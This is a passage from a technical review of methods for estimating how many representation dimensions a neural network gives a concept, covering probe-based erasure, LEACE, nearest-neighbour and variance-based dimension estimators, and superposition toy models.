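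This matters for the auditor because the value of a may have no effect on the network's output. A following layer that takes weighted sums can undo the mixing exactly. Two networks could then have the same output and loss on every input, and the concept would be worth the same to the objective in both, even though one had a count of one and the other a count of two.

Jin and colleagues extend the example to a concept with r numbers, such as the sine and cosine of a heading, for which r is two. The probe then has r outputs, and each round deletes all of the probe's directions, as in the video study. The procedure deletes r directions in total if a is zero and 2r otherwise, although r dimensions suffice in both cases.

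### Finite samples and real activations

Exact results of this kind might not matter in practice if the leftover signal were too weak for the usual stopping rule to detect. Jin and colleagues therefore ran the video study's procedure on artificial data, using the same optimiser settings and thresholds. They drew random angles, took the sine and cosine as S, and mixed in two noise variables to make four activations. Two dimensions contain the angle, so a correct count would be one successful probe.

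With 4,000 examples and 20 runs for each value of a, every run at a = 0 and a = 0.25 had exactly one successful probe. Every run at the five tested values from 0.5 to 2 had at least two. The formula above predicts this split. After the first deletion, S accounts for a²/(a² + (1 + a²)²) of the remaining variance, and the procedure stops if this share is below 0.1. The predicted share is about 0.05 at a = 0.25 and 0.20 at a = 1, where the runs averaged 0.195.

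Probes also kept succeeding after the procedure should have run out of directions. At a = 1, an average of 5.75 probes succeeded, even though Jin and colleagues stopped each run at eight. Counting two dimensions per probe, as Joseph and colleagues do for heading, gives 11.5 dimensions in a space with only four. The procedure doesn't require a later probe's weights to be at right angles to the directions already deleted, so successive deletions can overlap and remove less than they seem to.

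Small samples inflate the count further. With 500 examples, a second probe succeeded in 9 of the 20 runs even at a = 0, where the correct count is one. Jin and colleagues also tested a label that depended on a single activation in a space of 1,024 dimensions, the same number as in the large V-JEPA 2. They estimated the line between the two class averages from a sample, deleted it, and trained a new probe on separate data. The new probe scored a random positive example above a random negative one 88 per cent of the time when they had estimated the line from 100 examples, 75 per cent with 1,000 and 57 per cent with 8,000. Deleting the true direction gave 50 per cent, the same as guessing.

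A concept with exactly one dimension can therefore survive deletion because a few hundred examples are too few to locate its direction. The video study had 392 clips for heading, so some of its 40 to 50 directions may be estimation error. The size of that error is unknown because Jin and colleagues did not rerun the original clips, and real activations, unlike those in this test, vary much more in some directions than in others.

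In another test, Jin and colleagues used eight independent variables and a target made of two of them, and deleted one direction at a time. When they only rotated the eight-dimensional space, the count was correctly two. When they stretched it so that the most stretched axis grew at least three times as much as the least stretched, the count was eight in all 200 trials. The test was severe, however, because deletion continued until no measurable covariance with the target remained. A practical threshold would often have stopped it sooner.

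The same sensitivity appears in V-JEPA 2. Jin and colleagues took its activations for photographs labelled by whether a hand is touching an object, and multiplied them by invertible matrices that stretched some directions up to ten times as much as others. They deleted ten directions, reversed the multiplication, and trained fresh probes. Before any deletion, a probe ranked a random pair of photographs correctly 82 per cent of the time in either version. After ten deletions, the figure was 67 per cent for the original activations and 78 per cent for the stretched ones, and the stretched activations scored higher in all 25 comparisons. In a related test, matrices that only rotated the activations made no difference. These experiments show that the erasure procedure can give different results for activations that contain the same information, but they do not estimate how many dimensions contact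 takes up.

### Whether a different metric repairs the count

The stretched and unstretched versions differ in which directions are at right angles, and each deletion depends on right angles. A metric is a rule that fixes lengths and angles, and the ordinary one treats each activation as a separate axis with the same unit. Jin and colleagues prove that both versions give the same count at every stage if every part of the procedure changes along with the activations. Multiplying the activations by a matrix A requires changing the metric G to AᵀGA and changing the probe and its penalty to match.

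The covariance metric makes this adjustment automatically, because it treats two directions as being at right angles if their scores are uncorrelated. In the two-variable example, the first probe's score is S. The score uncorrelated with it is N, so the first deletion leaves only N and the count is one for every value of a. In the eight-dimensional test, using the covariance metric gave the correct count of two in every trial.

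The covariance metric gets these answers in a way that removes the information the auditor wanted. The first probe's weights are w = Σ⁻¹c. A direction v is at right angles to w under this metric if wᵀΣv = 0, which simplifies to cᵀv = 0. Every score that survives the deletion therefore has zero covariance with the label, and the next least-squares probe must fail. With enough data, the count is then the cross-covariance rank. However the network was trained, that rank is at most one for physical possibility and at most two for a heading coded as sine and cosine.

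The theorem does not require any particular metric. It applies equally if the auditor starts with the ordinary metric in one network and carries it over to another, but that requires a matrix connecting the two, which separately trained networks may not have. The covariance metric needs no such matrix, but it depends on the data, because a different mix of clips changes which scores are correlated.

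One reasonable argument for the ordinary metric is that the angles between activations may not be arbitrary, because training usually adjusts a network's weights in its own coordinates and common penalties on large weights also depend on those coordinates. A count based on ordinary right angles might then reflect something about training that a coordinate-free number would not. Someone would have to show this in networks where the value of each concept is known. The theorem gives no reason to expect it, and the pattern across layers in V-JEPA 2 is some evidence against it.

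The steering results survive this criticism, as Jin and colleagues acknowledge, because they come from editing the network's own activations. Whatever coordinates are used, 20 probes steered the reading much better than five. But steering improved gradually as Joseph and colleagues added probes, so it doesn't identify one number as the dimension of heading.

### Erasing a concept in one step

If repeated erasure overcounts because each deletion is inefficient, the natural remedy is a single deletion that removes no more than necessary. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues derived one in *LEACE* (2023), short for "least-squares concept erasure". They prove that no linear probe can beat a constant guess at a categorical label exactly when every class has the same mean representation, or equivalently when no activation has any covariance with the label. (They measure a probe's success by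 a standard kind of loss, not by accuracy.) Their method meets this condition with the smallest possible average change to the representations:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ).

Here μ is the mean representation. The matrix W rescales the activations to be uncorrelated with equal variance, P picks out the directions that covary with the label, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. The formula subtracts only the part of the representation that P picks out.

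Belrose and colleagues needed to remove only 17 dimensions to erase information about 18 parts of speech from BERT. After twenty rounds of iterative nullspace projection had removed 360 dimensions, a probe could still predict the part of speech better than by guessing the most common one.

The method can remove at most 17 directions for a label with 18 values (18 − 1). For a label with two values it removes at most one, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes, so the auditor cannot use it to rank two-valued concepts.

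That ceiling can also mislead when the labels are only a sample of the possible values. Naowarat and colleagues studied HuBERT, a network trained on recorded speech. They used LEACE to estimate the subspace that identifies the speaker from 40 speakers, then tested it on 40 others. A probe identified the new speakers with 79.9 per cent accuracy from the full representation, 48.9 per cent from inside the 40-dimensional speaker subspace, and 54.4 per cent from outside it, so the estimated subspace had missed much of what distinguishes speakers. When they instead estimated the subspace from the recordings used to train the probe, accuracy outside it fell to 2.7 per cent, no better than guessing.

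The 39 phones were the same in every set of recordings, and their subspace carried over much better. A probe inside it reached 82.6 per cent accuracy, against 87.8 for the full representation, although a probe outside it still reached 29.6 per cent. An auditor who counted dimensions with these 40 speakers would have found about as many for speaker as for phone, because the two label sets are almost the same size.

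Naowarat and colleagues had data from 1,172 speakers, so they could estimate larger subspaces. Outside a 40-dimensional subspace, accuracy at identifying new speakers was still 39.7 per cent. This fell to 15.4 per cent with 200 dimensions and 6.9 per cent with 500. Speaker identity thus seems to need hundreds of the layer's 768 dimensions, but the number depends on how much leftover accuracy the auditor will accept. Many of the 500 dimensions would also count towards phones. A probe could identify the phone about 70 per cent of the time from the 500-dimensional speaker subspace, and about 83 per cent of the time from the remaining 268 dimensions.

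## Estimating dimension from distances and variance

The counts in the previous section depend on labels, and most also depend on a rule for when a probe has failed. Other estimators use only the positions of the representations in activation space. Some use the distances between neighbouring points to estimate the intrinsic dimension of the surface where the representations lie. Others measure how many directions the variance spreads over.

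These estimators don't use labels, so they measure the dimension of a set of representations, not of a concept. If an auditor applies them to clips in which balls differ in heading, speed and starting position, the estimate reflects variation in all three. To get a figure for heading alone, the auditor has to vary only the heading, or average the representations of all clips that share a heading. For a category such as "noun", researchers usually collect many examples, and the estimate depends on which ones they choose.

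### Ratios of distances

TwoNN ("two nearest neighbours") uses two distances for each point, r₁ to its nearest neighbour and r₂ to its second nearest. It assumes that the points around any given point are scattered at random with constant density (Doimo, 2025, *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*).

The volume within a distance r of a point grows as r^d, where d is the dimension. Exactly one point lies closer than r₂, and it is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r₂. The chance that it lies within r₂/μ of the centre is the ratio of the two volumes, (1/μ)^d, so

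P(r₂/r₁ > μ) = μ^(−d).

The ratio therefore follows a power law. On a line, r₂ is more than twice r₁ half the time. In 20 dimensions, this happens about once in a million times. The logarithm of the ratio exceeds t with probability e^(−dt), which is an exponential distribution with mean 1/d, so the estimate is

d̂ = 1 / (mean of log(r₂/r₁)).

A mean of 0.050 gives an estimate of 20 dimensions, and a mean of 0.045 gives about 22. In both cases the second neighbour is typically about 5 per cent farther away than the first, so a tiny change in relative distances adds about two dimensions to the estimate. The same change of 0.005 would barely affect the estimate for a low-dimensional set, where a mean of 0.500 gives 2 dimensions and 0.495 gives 2.02.

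Chance alone can produce differences of this size. The standard deviation of an exponential distribution equals its mean, so with n points the estimate has a relative error of about 1/√n, if the ratios are roughly independent. For the 392 clips in the video study of heading, that would be about 5 per cent, or one dimension for an estimate of 20. Two concepts with the same dimension could easily have estimates of 20 and 22.

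The maximum-likelihood estimator, which Levina and Bickel introduced in 2004, extends the method to k neighbours. If Tᵢ is the distance to the i-th neighbour, each of the k − 1 closer neighbours supplies a log ratio with mean 1/d, and the estimate at a point x is

d̂(x) = 1 / [(1/(k − 1)) Σ log(Tₖ/Tᵢ)].

Levina and Bickel averaged these estimates over all points. As Doimo notes, MacKay later showed that maximizing the likelihood gives the harmonic mean, which averages the reciprocals and inverts the result. If two points have estimates of 10 and 30, the ordinary mean is 20 and the harmonic mean is 15. An auditor comparing published figures has to check which mean the researchers used.

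Gride, the generalised ratios intrinsic dimension estimator, compares the distances to the j-th and 2j-th neighbours. Under the same assumption, their ratio μ has the density

p(μ) = d(μ^d − 1)^(j−1) / [B(j, j) μ^((2j−1)d+1)],

where B is the beta function, which here only makes the probabilities add up to one. Setting j = 1 gives TwoNN. For larger j there is no simple formula for the estimate, so a program searches for the value of d that makes the observed ratios most probable. Raising j widens the neighbourhood without discarding any data.

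Doimo uses 20,000 points on a spiral in a plane, each shifted by a little random noise, to show why the width matters. A spiral is one-dimensional, but the estimate is two when neighbours are closer together than the size of the noise, because the noise scatters the points in both directions. The estimate falls to one when the distance between neighbours is more than ten times the size of the noise. Both estimates are accurate at their own scale. To choose between them, Doimo looks for a plateau, a range of scales over which the estimate stays the same.

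TwoNN also assumes that points are scattered randomly, and its estimate can be badly wrong when they aren't. In *IdEst*, Mordacq, Kalogeiton and Oudot (2026) placed up to 200 points at even intervals along a one-dimensional helix. As they added points, the TwoNN estimate grew without limit. When points are evenly spaced along a curve, a point's two nearest neighbours are equally far away, so the log of the ratio of their distances is zero and its reciprocal is infinite. Clips made on a regular grid, such as eight evenly spaced headings, can cause the same problem.

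### Errors from high dimension, noise and scale

The derivation assumes that neighbours are close enough for the density around a point to be constant, but in high dimensions they aren't close. Among 5,000 points spread evenly through a 50-dimensional ball, the one nearest the centre typically lies about 84 per cent of the way to the edge. Schulte and Rügamer sampled 5,000 points from each of several balls of known dimension and found that TwoNN and maximum likelihood both underestimated the dimension, by a margin that grew steeply as the dimension increased. For a 50-dimensional ball, the shortfall was about the same however many dimensions the surrounding space had.

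Noise raises the estimates. In *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Ong, Bobrowski and colleagues (2026) report TwoNN estimates for a 6-dimensional and a 10-dimensional sphere, both in an 11-dimensional space. Without noise, the estimates are 5.85 and 9.40. At the highest noise level they report, the estimates are 10.23 and 10.51, a gap of only 0.28 between spheres that differ by four dimensions.

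Adly (2026), in *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, tested the estimators before applying them to small networks. The test used 500 points on spheres of known dimension in a 32-dimensional space, with noise of 0.05, to match the conditions of the network measurements. For true dimensions from 1 to 8, TwoNN gave estimates 2 to 18 times too high, including 18.7 for a circle, which has one dimension. The participation ratio also failed, because it is a linear measure and a sphere is curved. The average error exceeded Adly's preset limit of 50 per cent, so Adly drew no conclusions from the dimensions measured in the networks.

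A rough calculation explains the 18.7. If the circle has radius one, 500 points on it are about 0.013 apart. Noise of 0.05 along each of 32 axes moves a point by about 0.28, more than twenty times that spacing, so the noise mostly determines which points are nearest neighbours. In a real representation, everything that varies apart from the concept acts as noise, including differences that the network represents well.

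Noise and high dimension cause errors in opposite directions, so an auditor can't correct an estimate by multiplying it by a constant. A ranking of concepts may also be wrong, since one concept's examples may be noisier than another's.

The number of neighbours can reverse a ranking too. Researchers have used these estimates to compare the complexity of linguistic phenomena, and *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026) tests such a comparison between nouns and prepositions. An audit would similarly compare two categories at the same layer. Osman and colleagues passed 10,000 examples of each category from Wikipedia through the language model Qwen3-8B and applied Gride with the 64th and 128th neighbours. Nouns had much higher estimates than prepositions in nearly every layer, but the noun sample contained more than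 2,600 different words and the preposition sample only about 43. When they used 25 words from each category, with 400 examples of each word, prepositions had the higher estimates.

They explain the reversal by how the representations cluster. Examples of the same word usually lie close together, even in different contexts. With N examples of n different words, each word has m = N/n examples. If the farther neighbour's rank k is below m, both neighbours can be examples of the same word, and the estimate measures how that word varies with context. If k/2 is at least m, both neighbours must be other words, and the estimate measures how the words are arranged. The shift from the first case to the second begins at n = N/k, which is about 78 words for N = 10,000 and k = 128. The original noun sample had far more words than this and the preposition sample had fewer, so the two estimates measured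 different things.

Osman and colleagues tested the formula with samples containing from 1 to 10,000 different nouns and with values of k from 16 to 512. The change occurred where they predicted in all eight language models, and maximum likelihood gave the same pattern as Gride. Samples with fewer different nouns had higher estimates below the change and lower estimates above it. The clustering was weaker in the last layers, where only about 20 to 40 per cent of the nearest neighbours in the most varied samples were the same word. At the change, the estimates had an extra peak in the late layers, which someone could easily mistake for a property of the network.

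Dimension estimates for vision models also depend on scale. In *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that maximum-likelihood estimates fell steadily as the number of neighbours increased. Estimates from small neighbourhoods predicted how well a model classified images, while those from large neighbourhoods were much less informative.

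### Counting directions by their variance

The participation ratio does not use neighbours. It starts from the covariance matrix of the activations, whose eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along a set of perpendicular axes. The ratio is

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ².

If three eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the participation ratio is three. For eigenvalues of 4, 1 and 1, the ratio is 6²/(16 + 1 + 1) = 36/18 = 2. The points still extend in three directions, but the ratio is lower because one direction accounts for two-thirds of the variance.

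The participation ratio and the intrinsic dimension differ on the two idealised curves from earlier. Headings on a flat circle have equal variance along two axes, so the participation ratio is 2. On the curve that bends through 40 dimensions, it is 40. The intrinsic dimension of both curves is 1, and TwoNN's estimate would approach 1 given enough randomly placed points without noise.

The participation ratio also depends on the number of examples. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, derived an approximate rule for the usual estimate from P inputs and Q recorded activations:

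1/estimate ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/true value.

The rule holds when all three numbers are large and the representations have similar lengths. The 1/Q term matters mainly in neuroscience, where researchers record only some of the neurons. An auditor can read every activation in a layer, so the remaining source of error is the limited number of inputs. If two concepts both have a true participation ratio of 50, the estimate would be about 33 for one with 100 examples and about 48 for one with 1,000. The auditor might conclude that the network devotes over 40% more dimensions to the second concept, when the only difference is the amount of data.

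Chun and colleagues traced the error to terms that pair an input with itself. These terms make up a large share of the calculation when the sample is small, but a negligible share when it is very large. The corrected estimator averages only over sets of different inputs and different activations. On artificial data with a true dimension of 50, it stayed close to 50 over a wide range of sample sizes, while the usual estimate was far too low for small samples.

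They also tested the corrected estimate on the language model Llama 3, using 483 sentences in each of nine languages. With only a tenth of the sentences, the usual estimate was much too low, though it still rose and fell at roughly the right layers. The corrected estimate from small samples agreed well with the one from all the sentences. The correction largely solves the problem of unequal sample sizes for the participation ratio, but it doesn't account for differences in what the samples contain, such as the number of distinct words.

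### Why the estimates rise when the dimension cannot

Schulte and Rügamer argue that in neural networks the estimates don't rise and fall with the true dimension. If they did, all the errors described so far might be tolerable. Schulte and Rügamer's theorem, introduced earlier, covers Lipschitz layers, which never stretch the distance between two points by more than a fixed factor L.

The proof compares small neighbourhoods before and after a layer. Every input within distance r of a point ends up within Lr of that point's output, so the output's neighbourhood contains at least as large a share of the data as the input's did. In d dimensions, this share shrinks like r^d as r goes to zero, and the factor L doesn't change the exponent. The share around the output therefore can't shrink with a higher power of r than the share around the input, so the dimension can't rise.

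The theorem has exceptions, such as layers that round their outputs or keep only the largest few. Standard self-attention, a central part of language models, meets the theorem's condition only if its inputs are bounded, as any finite set of inputs is. These exceptions are too narrow to explain the results in many image and language networks, where estimates rise through the early layers and fall later on.

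The estimates might have risen because images of different classes lie on separate surfaces and mixing them distorts the estimate. To test this, Schulte and Rügamer measured seven classes from the image collection ImageNet separately, with 500 images from each. In the image classifier ResNet-34, the estimates still rose within single classes.

To find the cause, they ran 10,000 passages from Wikipedia through three language models and examined the distances used to compute the estimates. In the early layers, the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts, which brought their ratios closer to one. For example, when a point's two nearest neighbours are at distances 1 and 1.2, the log ratio is 0.18 and the estimated dimension is about 5.5. If both distances grow by 5, to 6 and 6.2, the log ratio falls to 0.033 and the estimate rises to about 30.

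Schulte and Rügamer then looked for the reason the distances grew. The lengths of the representations grew in much the same pattern. The angles between representations changed little from layer to layer, and every layer of these models has 4,096 activations, so neither explains the growth. But greater length can't be the whole explanation, because multiplying every activation by ten also multiplies every distance by ten and leaves the ratios unchanged. In the convolutional image networks, lengths even tended to fall with depth.

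A better match was the spread of variance, which they measured by entropy. If pᵢ is the share of the total variance along axis i, the entropy is

S = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

Entropy is zero if one axis has all the variance, and log n if n axes share it equally. Taking the exponential of the entropy gives a count of directions, much like the participation ratio. For variances of 4, 1 and 1, this count is about 2.4. Across the layers of language models, convolutional networks and vision transformers, the entropy rose and fell in a pattern very similar to that of the dimension estimates. Schulte and Rügamer conclude that the estimates probably reflect how widely variance spreads over directions.

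A similar pattern across layers does not prove that the distance-based estimates depend on how variance is spread, but there is a mathematical reason to expect it. If the representations follow a normal distribution, the squared distance between two random points has a variance of 2/PR times the square of its mean. Spreading the variance over more directions therefore makes all distances more alike, which brings the ratios towards one and raises the estimates. This connection weakens when points are dense enough to show the shape of the surface. With enough points on the curve that bends through 40 dimensions, TwoNN would fall towards one while the entropy would still give a count of 40.

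### What an auditor can still compare

The theorem compares successive layers of one network on the same inputs. It doesn't rule out real differences in dimension between two concepts at one layer, or between two networks trained on different objectives, which are the comparisons an auditor wants to make. One concept may have more independent variables than another. The true dimensions of two networks' representations would also differ if one network mapped all headings to a single point and the other kept them distinct.

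However, the theorem limits what some of these comparisons can show. Suppose the auditor makes one set of clips that differ only in heading and another that differ only in speed, and that small changes in either make proportionately small changes in the pixels. Each set of inputs is then one-dimensional. If the network's layers are Lipschitz, the representations of each set have an intrinsic dimension of at most one at every layer, whatever the training objective. If the estimates were 12 for heading and 5 for speed, the gap could not be a real difference of 7 in intrinsic dimension.

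The difference might still reflect how widely each concept's variance spreads, which can vary with training. An auditor interested in that spread would do better to measure it directly with the corrected participation ratio or the entropy. But a wider spread doesn't mean the network emphasises a concept more. If a layer has variances of 1, 1 and 1, its participation ratio is 3. If training makes one direction more prominent by raising its variance to 4, the ratio falls to 2. If training instead increases all three variances equally, the ratio stays at 3. The auditor needs the variance share to find out how much of the layer's variance belongs to a concept.

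Distance-based estimates can still be useful even if they aren't true dimensions. Mordacq and colleagues used an estimator based on the shortest set of links that joins all the points. For n points, the total length of the links grows roughly as n^((d−1)/d), so the growth rate gives an estimate of d. Across 33 vision models, lower estimates went with higher linear-probe accuracy (rank correlation about −0.8). Yu and colleagues likewise found that models with lower local estimates classified images better. These results count against assuming that a larger dimension means a better representation, but they describe whole representations, so they don't refute a claim about single concepts.

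Several controls would make a comparison between concepts more trustworthy:

- **Matched samples.** Each concept needs the same number of examples, or an estimator that corrects for the difference. The samples should also match in the number of distinct items and the number of examples per item, as the nouns and prepositions show.
- **Several scales.** A difference that reverses when the auditor changes the number of neighbours can't support a general ranking. For categories made up of repeated items, the auditor should check whether the neighbours are mostly examples of the same item.
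- **Synthetic calibration.** The auditor should test the estimator on artificial points of known dimension, with the same sample size, number of activations and approximate noise as the real data.
- **Shuffled labels.** The auditor should repeat the measurement after assigning the concept's labels to examples at random. If the result hardly changes, it describes the layer or the sample rather than the concept.

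Calibration can also improve an estimator. Ong and colleagues fitted theirs to artificial normally distributed data with the same sample size as the data being measured. On spheres of 10 to 40 dimensions, it came close to the true values, while TwoNN, Gride and maximum likelihood underestimated them. But the fit depended on the range of dimensions in the artificial data, so the auditor needs a rough idea of the dimension beforehand. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (2026) calibrates distances and angles separately and examines when the two support the same estimate. If they disagree, the artificial data may be a poor model of the real representations.

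Shuffled labels can give a higher participation ratio than real ones. If the average representations of eight headings are evenly spaced around a flat circle, their participation ratio is 2. After shuffling, the averages differ only by chance, and if those differences spread over many directions, the ratio will be close to 7.

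## Why training might give important features more room

Premise 3 says that training gives a concept more dimensionality the more that concept lowers the loss. The best case for it comes from toy models, which are networks small enough for researchers to choose the features, set how much each one matters to the loss, and work out how the network should arrange them.

### Sharing a dimension

Many neurons respond to several unrelated features. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) investigates one possible explanation, called superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A layer with n dimensions can fit only n directions at right angles to each other, so any extra features need directions that overlap with others. Reading one feature then also picks up part of the features it overlaps with, which the paper calls interference.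 Interference causes little error if the features are sparse, meaning that each is zero on most inputs, because overlapping features are then rarely active together.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this research, works through a small example. Two independent features, f₁ and f₂, each equal 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The layer has a single activation, h = f₁ − f₂. The network reads the features back with a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. ReLU(h) gives f₁ and ReLU(−h) gives f₂. Both outputs are correct unless the two features are active together, because then they cancel out and the network misses both.

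Suppose each feature is active on 10 per cent of inputs. They coincide on 1 per cent, so sharing the dimension gives each an average squared error of 0.01. The network could instead use the dimension for f₁ alone and always guess the average, 0.1, for f₂, which would make the errors 0 and 0.09. If the loss multiplies the two errors by importances I₁ and I₂, it is 0.01(I₁ + I₂) with sharing and 0.09I₂ with only f₁. Sharing therefore gives a lower loss unless one feature is more than eight times as important as the other. This illustrates premise 3: with I₂ fixed at 1, the best arrangement gives f₁ none of the dimension while I₁ is below 1/8, half of it between 1/8 and 8, and all of it above 8.

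The thresholds depend on how often the features are active. At 20 per cent, they are 1/3 and 3. If the features are active more than a third of the time, sharing is never worthwhile, and the more important feature gets the whole dimension.

Elhage and colleagues found the same three outcomes in networks that they trained. Their main model multiplies a list of features x by a matrix W to get a shorter list of activations, and then tries to recover the original:

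x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Column Wᵢ of the matrix is the direction of feature i, and b is a list of constants. The loss is the sum of Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where Iᵢ is the importance the researchers chose for feature i. In one experiment, the network had two dimensions for five features of different importance. When all the features were always active, the two most important got a dimension each and the other three got none. When each feature was zero 80 per cent of the time, the four most important formed two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, all five features were represented, and their directions formed a pentagon.

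To measure how much of a dimension each feature gets, Elhage and colleagues compare the strength of its direction with everything that overlaps it. The result is the same as the capacity of Scherlis and colleagues:

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ·Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)².

A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1. Each member of an opposite pair has 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2, and each corner of the pentagon has 2/5. The numerator is also one of the terms in the denominator, so no feature can have a capacity above 1. Scherlis and colleagues prove that the capacities in a layer add up to at most its number of dimensions, so the features share a limited total.

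### The allocation rule

Suppose that extra capacity never raises the loss and that the network can divide a fixed budget of capacity among features in any way. If two features each have a fraction of a dimension, moving a little capacity from one to the other lowers the total loss whenever the second feature's gain reduces the loss by more than the first's reduction raises it. No such transfer can help at the optimum, so extra capacity must lower the loss at the same rate, −∂L/∂Cᵢ, for every feature with a capacity between 0 and 1. The rate may be higher for a feature with a full dimension and lower for a feature with none. This argument doesn't depend on the exact formula for capacity.

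This supports premise 3, because a feature gets room according to how much that room lowers the loss. But it also means that the two measures of value introduced earlier give different results. The next improvement would lower the loss by the same amount for all the features that share dimensions, even if one has three times the capacity of another. If capacity tracks value at all, it must track how much the feature has already lowered the loss.

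Scherlis and colleagues solve the problem exactly for a network that has to compute y = Σ vᵢxᵢ² with fewer neurons than features. The importance of feature i is the coefficient vᵢ, and the loss is the squared error. The features are independent, with mean 0, variance 1 and the same kurtosis k, which is the average of x⁴. Kurtosis is high when most of the variation comes from rare, large values. It is 3 for a normal distribution. For a feature that is active with probability p and then takes any value in a range around zero with equal probability, it is 1.8/p, so sparser features have higher kurtosis. For k above 3, the best capacities are

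Cᵢ = [(k − 1)/(k − 3)] · vᵢ/λ − 2/(k − 3),

with anything below 0 raised to 0 and anything above 1 lowered to 1. The number λ is whatever makes the capacities add up to the number of dimensions. A feature gets a full dimension if its importance is above λ and nothing if it is below 2λ/(k − 1).

Take four features with importances of 4, 1, 0.8 and 0.2, two dimensions, and a kurtosis of 9. Suppose the first feature gets a full dimension and the last gets nothing. The middle two then share the remaining dimension, so

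(8/6)(1 + 0.8)/λ − 2(2/6) = 1,

which gives λ = 1.44. The cut-offs are 1.44 and 0.36, which confirms the guess about the first and last features. The second has a capacity of 1.333/1.44 − 0.333 = 0.59, and the third has 0.41. The same calculation at a kurtosis of 5 gives λ = 1.2 and capacities of 0.67 and 0.33.

| Importance | Active 60% of the time (k = 3) | Active 36% (k = 5) | Active 20% (k = 9) | Active 5% (k = 36) |
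|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.06 |

Doubling the first feature's importance to 8 changes nothing in the table, but it quadruples the loss from ignoring that feature, which is (k − 1)vᵢ². At a kurtosis of 9, representing the first feature lowers the loss by 128, or by 512 once its importance has doubled. Representing the second lowers it by 6.8, and the third by 3.8. Capacity therefore ranks features by importance only between the two cut-offs, so an auditor could not use it to distinguish a feature just above the upper cut-off from one a hundred times as important.

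Even between the cut-offs, a feature's capacity can change when its own importance does not. At a kurtosis of 9, raising the second feature's importance from 1 to 1.2 raises its capacity to 0.67 and lowers the third feature's capacity from 0.41 to 0.33, though the third feature's importance stays the same.

Sparsity also affects capacity. The second feature's capacity falls from 1 to 0.53 across the table while its importance stays the same. Elhage and colleagues started with a model that arranged five equally important features in a pentagon, then made only one of them rarer. The others moved towards it and took some of its space. When it was active about 2.5 times less often than the rest, the model stopped representing it, and the remaining four formed two opposite pairs. An auditor would therefore need to know how often each concept occurs before reading its capacity as a sign of importance.

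Some of these results depend on the type of network. In the quadratic model with six features and three dimensions, a feature gets its own dimension once it is 2.5 times as important as each of the others, regardless of kurtosis. Scherlis and colleagues found that the model of Elhage and colleagues, with the same numbers of features and dimensions, could keep a feature in superposition even when it was orders of magnitude more important than the rest. In that model, equally important features can also have unequal capacities. For example, five features in three dimensions may form a triangle and an opposite pair at right angles to it. Each feature in the triangle then has a capacity of 2/3 and each in the pair has 1/2, although the loss weights all five equally.

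### Concepts that take up many dimensions

The allocation rule applies to each feature separately. For concepts made up of several features, adding up the results can give the wrong ranking.

Suppose concept A is a single feature with an importance of 4, and concept B is two features with an importance of 2 each. They compete with one other feature, of importance 1, for three dimensions, and the kurtosis is 9. In the solution, λ is 2.22, A gets 1 dimension, and B gets 0.87 for each of its features, or 1.73 in total. But A lowers the loss by 128 and B by only about 62, so B has more dimensions but is worth less than half as much to the objective, even though the network has allocated its capacity optimally.

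The theory allows this, because researchers choose the number of features before training and no rule links the number in a concept to the concept's value. A concept's features also tend to occur together, whereas the quadratic model assumes they are independent. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two dimensions on three pairs of features. The two features in each pair were always active together. When the features were very sparse, the networks represented all six separately. As the features became more common, the networks merged each pair into a single feature, one pair after another. The number of features a network keeps for a concept can therefore change while their importance stays the same.

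Premise 3 can still reasonably extend to whole concepts. Suppose a concept has many possible features, from major to minor. If the objective raises the importance of all of them by the same factor, some of the minor ones should pass the lower cut-off and gain some capacity. The concept would then take up more dimensions as its value rose, at least until no features remained below the cut-off.

### A linear bottleneck

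A simpler network without ReLUs makes this extension exact. The network multiplies its input x by one matrix to get r activations and multiplies those by a second matrix to get its predictions. The two steps together amount to a single matrix M, whose rank is at most r because everything passes through r activations. Suppose the inputs are uncorrelated and have a variance of one, and let R = E[yxᵀ] be the matrix of average products between the targets y and the inputs. The loss gives each output a weight, and Q is the diagonal matrix of these weights. Expanding the square gives

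expected loss = constant + ‖Q^(1/2)(R − M)‖²,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. Training can only change the last term, so the best M makes Q^(1/2)M as close as possible to Q^(1/2)R.

Any matrix can be split into singular directions. Each links an input direction to an output direction, and its singular value is the strength of that link. By the Eckart–Young theorem, the closest matrix of rank r keeps only the r largest singular values. The bottleneck therefore keeps the r strongest directions after weighting, and each direction it drops adds the square of its weighted strength to the loss. Elhage and colleagues observed the same behaviour in the linear version of their toy model, which always learned the most important features and gave each its own dimension.

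For example, suppose the network has r = 3 and must predict outputs that depend on heading and physical possibility. Heading has three directions, with strengths of 4, 2 and 1. Possibility has two, with strengths of 3 and 1.5, and the two concepts share no directions. Giving the possibility outputs a weight of q multiplies the strengths of the possibility directions by √q.

| Weight q on possibility | Dimensions for possibility | Dimensions for heading |
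|---|---|---|
| Below 1/9 | 0 | 3 |
| Between 1/9 and 16/9 | 1 | 2 |
| Above 16/9 | 2 | 1 |

The second possibility direction, for instance, enters when 1.5√q passes 2, the strength of the second heading direction.

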